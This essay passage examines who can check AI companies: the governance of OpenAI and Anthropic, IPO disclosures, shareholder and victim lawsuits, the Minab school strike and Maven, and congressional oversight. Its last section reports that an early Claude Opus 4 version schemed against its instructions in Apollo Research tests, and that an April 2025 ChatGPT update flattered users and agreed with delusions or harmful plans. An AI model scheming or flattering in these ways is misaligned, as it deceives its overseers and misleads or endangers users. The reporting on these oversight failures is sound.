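The episode is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded that the reason for the dismissal was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. Former directors testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor, and repeated that Altman had misled them (Fortune,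 2026). The jury found against Musk on May 18, 2026.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors.

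The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to block OpenAI's restructuring. They agreed not to in return for several promises. On questions of safety or security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of important changes to its governance.

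These conditions are stronger than anything Boeing's shareholders won in court, and they came before an accident. They also remove the legal problem that arises when a safety measure costs owners more than they stand to lose, because an OpenAI director who pays for such a measure is doing what the company promised.

It is less clear who would make a reluctant board use these powers. At the time of the restructuring, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. OpenAI promised to add a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board within a year. The foundation also held a stake in the company worth about $130 billion, so a delay that hurt the share price would reduce the money it could give away.

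Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's. According to Fortune, these are the only three companies ever to let a mission's guardians override investors, and Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring did not solve the underlying problem. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever got around this by selling the Israeli business to a local company, and the independent board sued. Guardians may make expensive decisions when they bear none of the cost, and the owners who do bear it will try to get around those decisions.

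### Who chooses Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep directors to that purpose, and designed it so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later.

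The trust can now elect four of the seven directors, although one of the four also needs someone else's approval. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty.

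Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Just before the sale, it gave its seven founders a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. The ordinary voting shares together have the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

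| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who elects most of the directors? | The foundation | The trust |
| Who elects the rest? | The foundation | The founders, in practice |
| Who chooses the people in charge of the foundation or trust? | The foundation's own board | The trustees |
| What can ordinary shareholders do about the board? | They have no say in who sits on it | They vote on three seats, but the founders can outvote them |

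The trust is therefore the only body at Anthropic that could assemble a board majority against the founders. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they would have to act through the directors they elect. If they wanted a model withdrawn, for example, they could not order the company to do it but could elect directors who would.

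The trust can lose its board majority by being slow to fill a seat. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out on October 7 that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

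Anthropic's founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). OpenAI's employees overruled a board in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees formally share in the same kind of power, and could use it to protect either the mission or the value of their stock. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look suited to good governance in general rather than to AI safety.

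Anthropic has also claimed an exemption from a stock exchange rule requiring the committee that nominates directors to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, so a manager learns in advance who will oversee the directors responsible for overseeing management.

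The founders' control can lapse. If fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days, the special share disappears. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder but also slows shareholders who have good reason to replace directors.

### Who can delay a model?

Before Anthropic releases a model, a team of its own researchers tests whether the model could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. Under a separate company policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the case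 for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks other companies are creating anyway.

So the person responsible for the company's revenue is usually one of the two people who decide whether the risk is acceptable. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee these decisions. In October its two members, both elected by the trust, were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Boeing's experience suggests that such a committee's effectiveness depends on whether it asks for individual test results or only for summaries.

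Sharma, who advises the OECD on AI accountability, proposes that directors ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. The purpose is to find out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of this. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Over 90 days that is

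$70.7 billion × 90/365 ≈ $17.4 billion.

Anthropic could afford to delay a new model. It kept about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to cover 90 days of these payments more than six times, and it could still sell its existing models during the delay. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Directors who believe that may see even an affordable delay as dangerous to the company.

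### Warnings in a prospectus

Anthropic's filing had more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Few companies have told investors that their industry might kill everyone. Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions this danger only briefly and treats the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company was trying to look as normal as possible.

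Securities law gives a company little reason to disclose more than a general warning. Such a warning helps to defend the company against a later claim that it hid the danger, and the test of what is material is based on harm to investors rather than to humanity. An investor who reads the phrase "existential risks" cannot work out from it which model failed which test. The company's technical reports on individual models are much more specific and useful, and anyone can read them without owning a share.

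Most investors will find it hard to sue over safety. According to Sharma, an outside shareholder who wants to enforce the trust's terms in court must have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year, alone or in a group, and must keep them until the case ends. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging by the 846.8 million, about 5% of the company, that it put into a charitable fund. About a third of the total belongs to Amazon, Google and the fund and carries no general vote. A tenth of the rest is about 1.1 billion shares, worth some $90 billion at the offer price of $83. An investor suing alone would therefore need almost as many shares as the 1.127 billion sold in the whole public offering (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the trust, but an investor's complaint would most likely be about them.

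This limit applies only to the trust. Delaware lets anyone with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. But the claim fails if the directors made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person might have made. People harmed by the company cannot bring this claim unless they own enough stock.

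Anthropic's investors have better access to court than those of SpaceX, which owns another AI developer, xAI. SpaceX used Texas law and private arbitration to stop its shareholders from suing as a class, though Bloomberg Government notes that individual claims about the share offering can stay in a Texas court. In June 2026 some shareholder advocates urged OpenAI and Anthropic to remain in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026), and Anthropic did. One of the advocates, Kyle Seeley of the New York state pension fund, said that avoiding Texas would address many of investors' concerns.

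### Votes and lawsuits at listed companies

Shareholders have had more chances to vote on AI at older technology companies. The proposals that won the most support asked for information. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a report on how the company used AI and the ethical rules it followed. That December, about 36% at Microsoft supported a report on where the company got its AI training data. Both proposals failed, but directors usually notice when a third of the vote goes against them.

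Neither proposal was about physical harm from AI, and a report on training data would not have revealed any. At some companies, a controlling shareholder can also defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposed would get at most about 39%. Investors may also lose the right to make proposals if the SEC ends the rule that grants it.

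The investor lawsuits closest to AI safety have been about cars. In one, Tesla shareholders claimed that the company had overstated how safe and capable its driver-assistance software was, and a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024. Even if the shareholders had won, Tesla would not have been required to change the software.

People who say AI harmed them have been much more active in court. Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) lists suits and complaints over suicides, a shooting, delusions, defamation, car accidents and discrimination. These are victims' claims, but they may change what a board has to do.

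### The lawyers' case for and against boards

Petrin, a Canadian law professor, thinks directors' existing duties are flexible enough to cover AI, but that judges have given directors almost no specific guidance about it, some of which victims' suits can provide. For instance, once courts have held companies liable for releasing a chatbot without a particular test, a board that never asks about that test will find it harder to claim it was paying attention. On this view, the two kinds of lawsuit work together, and boards' oversight will improve as the outside law develops.

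Petrin also describes a gap that could weaken this. Some kinds of liability require that someone knew of a danger or intended the harm, but an AI system can do damage that nobody at the company expected. The duty of oversight has the same weakness, because directors breach it only if they act in bad faith. If a model's behavior surprises its own engineers, directors can truthfully say they saw no red flags. Petrin suggests that the law may eventually judge the company as a whole and give much less weight to managers' personal fault. That would help victims get compensation, but it would also remove one of the few reasons directors have to worry personally.

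Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, is more skeptical of trusting companies. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he points to tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline, which companies sold at a profit while society paid for much of the damage. By the time society was paying, shareholders had often recovered their whole investment, and they did not have to give the money back. Strine also thinks that large investors push managers for quick returns. He compares the result to a badly refereed soccer game, in which even the cleanest players start to foul. If that is right, a conscientious board cannot stay cautious for long when its competitors take more risks.

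Strine would therefore start with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm its AI causes whether or not anyone was careless. If the company were too small to pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership until it reached someone who could. Strine accepts that a company might later earn a defense by proving with reliable evidence that its system was safe.

Limited liability would weaken the threat of having to pay damages even at a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly the value expected for Anthropic before its offering. If the company's AI did $30 trillion of damage, the owners would bear at most 5% of the loss. If an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The threat of paying afterward therefore does not work for the worst dangers, and somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous AI from being released.

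The best argument for taking boards seriously is that a director can act on a safety concern without waiting for a law, a lawsuit or an accident. Public benefit corporations make this easier, since their directors can put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders. But neither OpenAI's structure nor Anthropic's requires the board to put safety first if most directors don't want to.

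### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that helps analysts sort through intelligence and find targets. In November Newsweek reported that Maven had helped to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

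Palantir answered that there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. Anthropic supplied the model but could not say what it had done, so the company's board and investors could not have learned this from its managers.

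The pace of the strikes does not settle the argument, because people may still have had time to check the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 20 teams shared the work, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, and some targets may have been on a list for months. The argument depends on how old the information about the school was, whether software or a person put the building on the list, and what the officer who approved the strike saw. The military's records should have the answers.

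According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, which was 271 days after the war began. The armed services committees can demand the records and read them in closed session. The Pentagon's inspector general can also search for them, though the defense secretary can stop such an inquiry on national-security grounds. Until the committees or the inspector general publish something, the public lacks the information it needs to judge how well either did or to begin holding anyone to account.

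Auditors had warned about military AI in general. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's AI center had not finished its rules for governing AI, and that military units and contractors protected AI data inconsistently. In June 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon was buying AI without department-wide guidance on how to do so. The 32 months between the second report and the strike should not count as lead time, because a reader of either report could have written better purchasing rules without thinking to check the date on a picture of a school.

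A law Congress passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The requirement doesn't cover systems that only recommend targets to an officer, even if the officer nearly always agrees. Members of Congress who want to know how often officers reject Maven's suggestions, and how long they take to decide, would have to ask for those numbers separately. An unusually low rejection rate could be an early warning, and the committees could collect this figure during exercises, without waiting for a real strike.

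### What Congress can demand from AI companies

Congress can question a private company without a licensing law. A committee can subpoena the company's documents and executives if the inquiry could inform legislation, and the company cannot refuse merely because the documents contain trade secrets. Members usually begin with a letter. In July 2024 five senators wrote to OpenAI about how it handled safety and treated employees who raised concerns. The company answered within about ten days and repeated a promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety, but the exchange gave the senators no way to check whether it was keeping that promise.

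A committee also cannot order a company to delay a model. It can embarrass managers, which may work well on a company that depends on public trust, or it can attach conditions to money. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Congress could require companies to share their safety tests to win such work. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so even the full $200 million would be about 1.2% of that quarter's sales. NASA could not have continued without its appropriation, whereas a leading AI company could do without the government's money, although it might miss the prestige.

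The president can sometimes use an existing law to oversee AI. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about military supplies, that required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He could end the requirement without Congress because Congress had never written it into law.

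Several bills would create firmer duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to licensing. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to an Energy Department testing program, and could not release them without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act, introduced the same month, would let victims sue over AI much as they can over a defective product, so it has something in common with Strine's proposal.

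Anthropic has been promoting a milder bill. According to The Next Web, Politico published a confidential draft in October 2026 that would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also bar the government from acting on the kind of evidence it usually has before an accident. For example, the engineers who worried about Challenger's O-rings could not have proved that the next launch would fail.

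Congress had not created a federal licensing system by early December, and bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled in September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Who found the problems first?

Developers and the outside testers they invite have found some serious faults before release. In 2025 Anthropic gave an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive people. In Apollo's tests the model schemed against its instructions so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic reported similar findings from its own tests. It attributed the behavior largely to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, changed the training, and concluded from further tests of its own that the final version no longer had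 the problem. It published this account when it released the model that May.

This looks like a problem caught in time, with a specific warning and a change before the public had access. Neither shareholders nor Congress played a visible part. It also depended on Anthropic choosing to invite the testers, listen to them and publish an unflattering result. Apollo could not have stopped the release if the company had ignored its advice.

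OpenAI did worse with an update to ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, which made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them even when they described delusions or harmful plans. Some of the company's testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for flattery and its other measurements looked good, so it released the update. Managers find it easy to overrule such vague early warnings when their measurements look good. Users noticed the problem almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. That was quick, but the update had already reached a large part of the public.

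On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and the company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The day after the report, Senator Hawley opened an investigation and demanded earlier drafts of the rules and the names of those responsible. Because Meta had already removed the passages, his investigation could add only an explanation of how staff had come to approve them.

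Military users have found faults too. In 2024, soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg how Maven compared with them at identifying tanks. They were correct about 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than half that in snow. The software has probably improved a lot since. But these figures measure only how well it recognizes what is in a picture, and they don't show whether the picture is current or ten years old.
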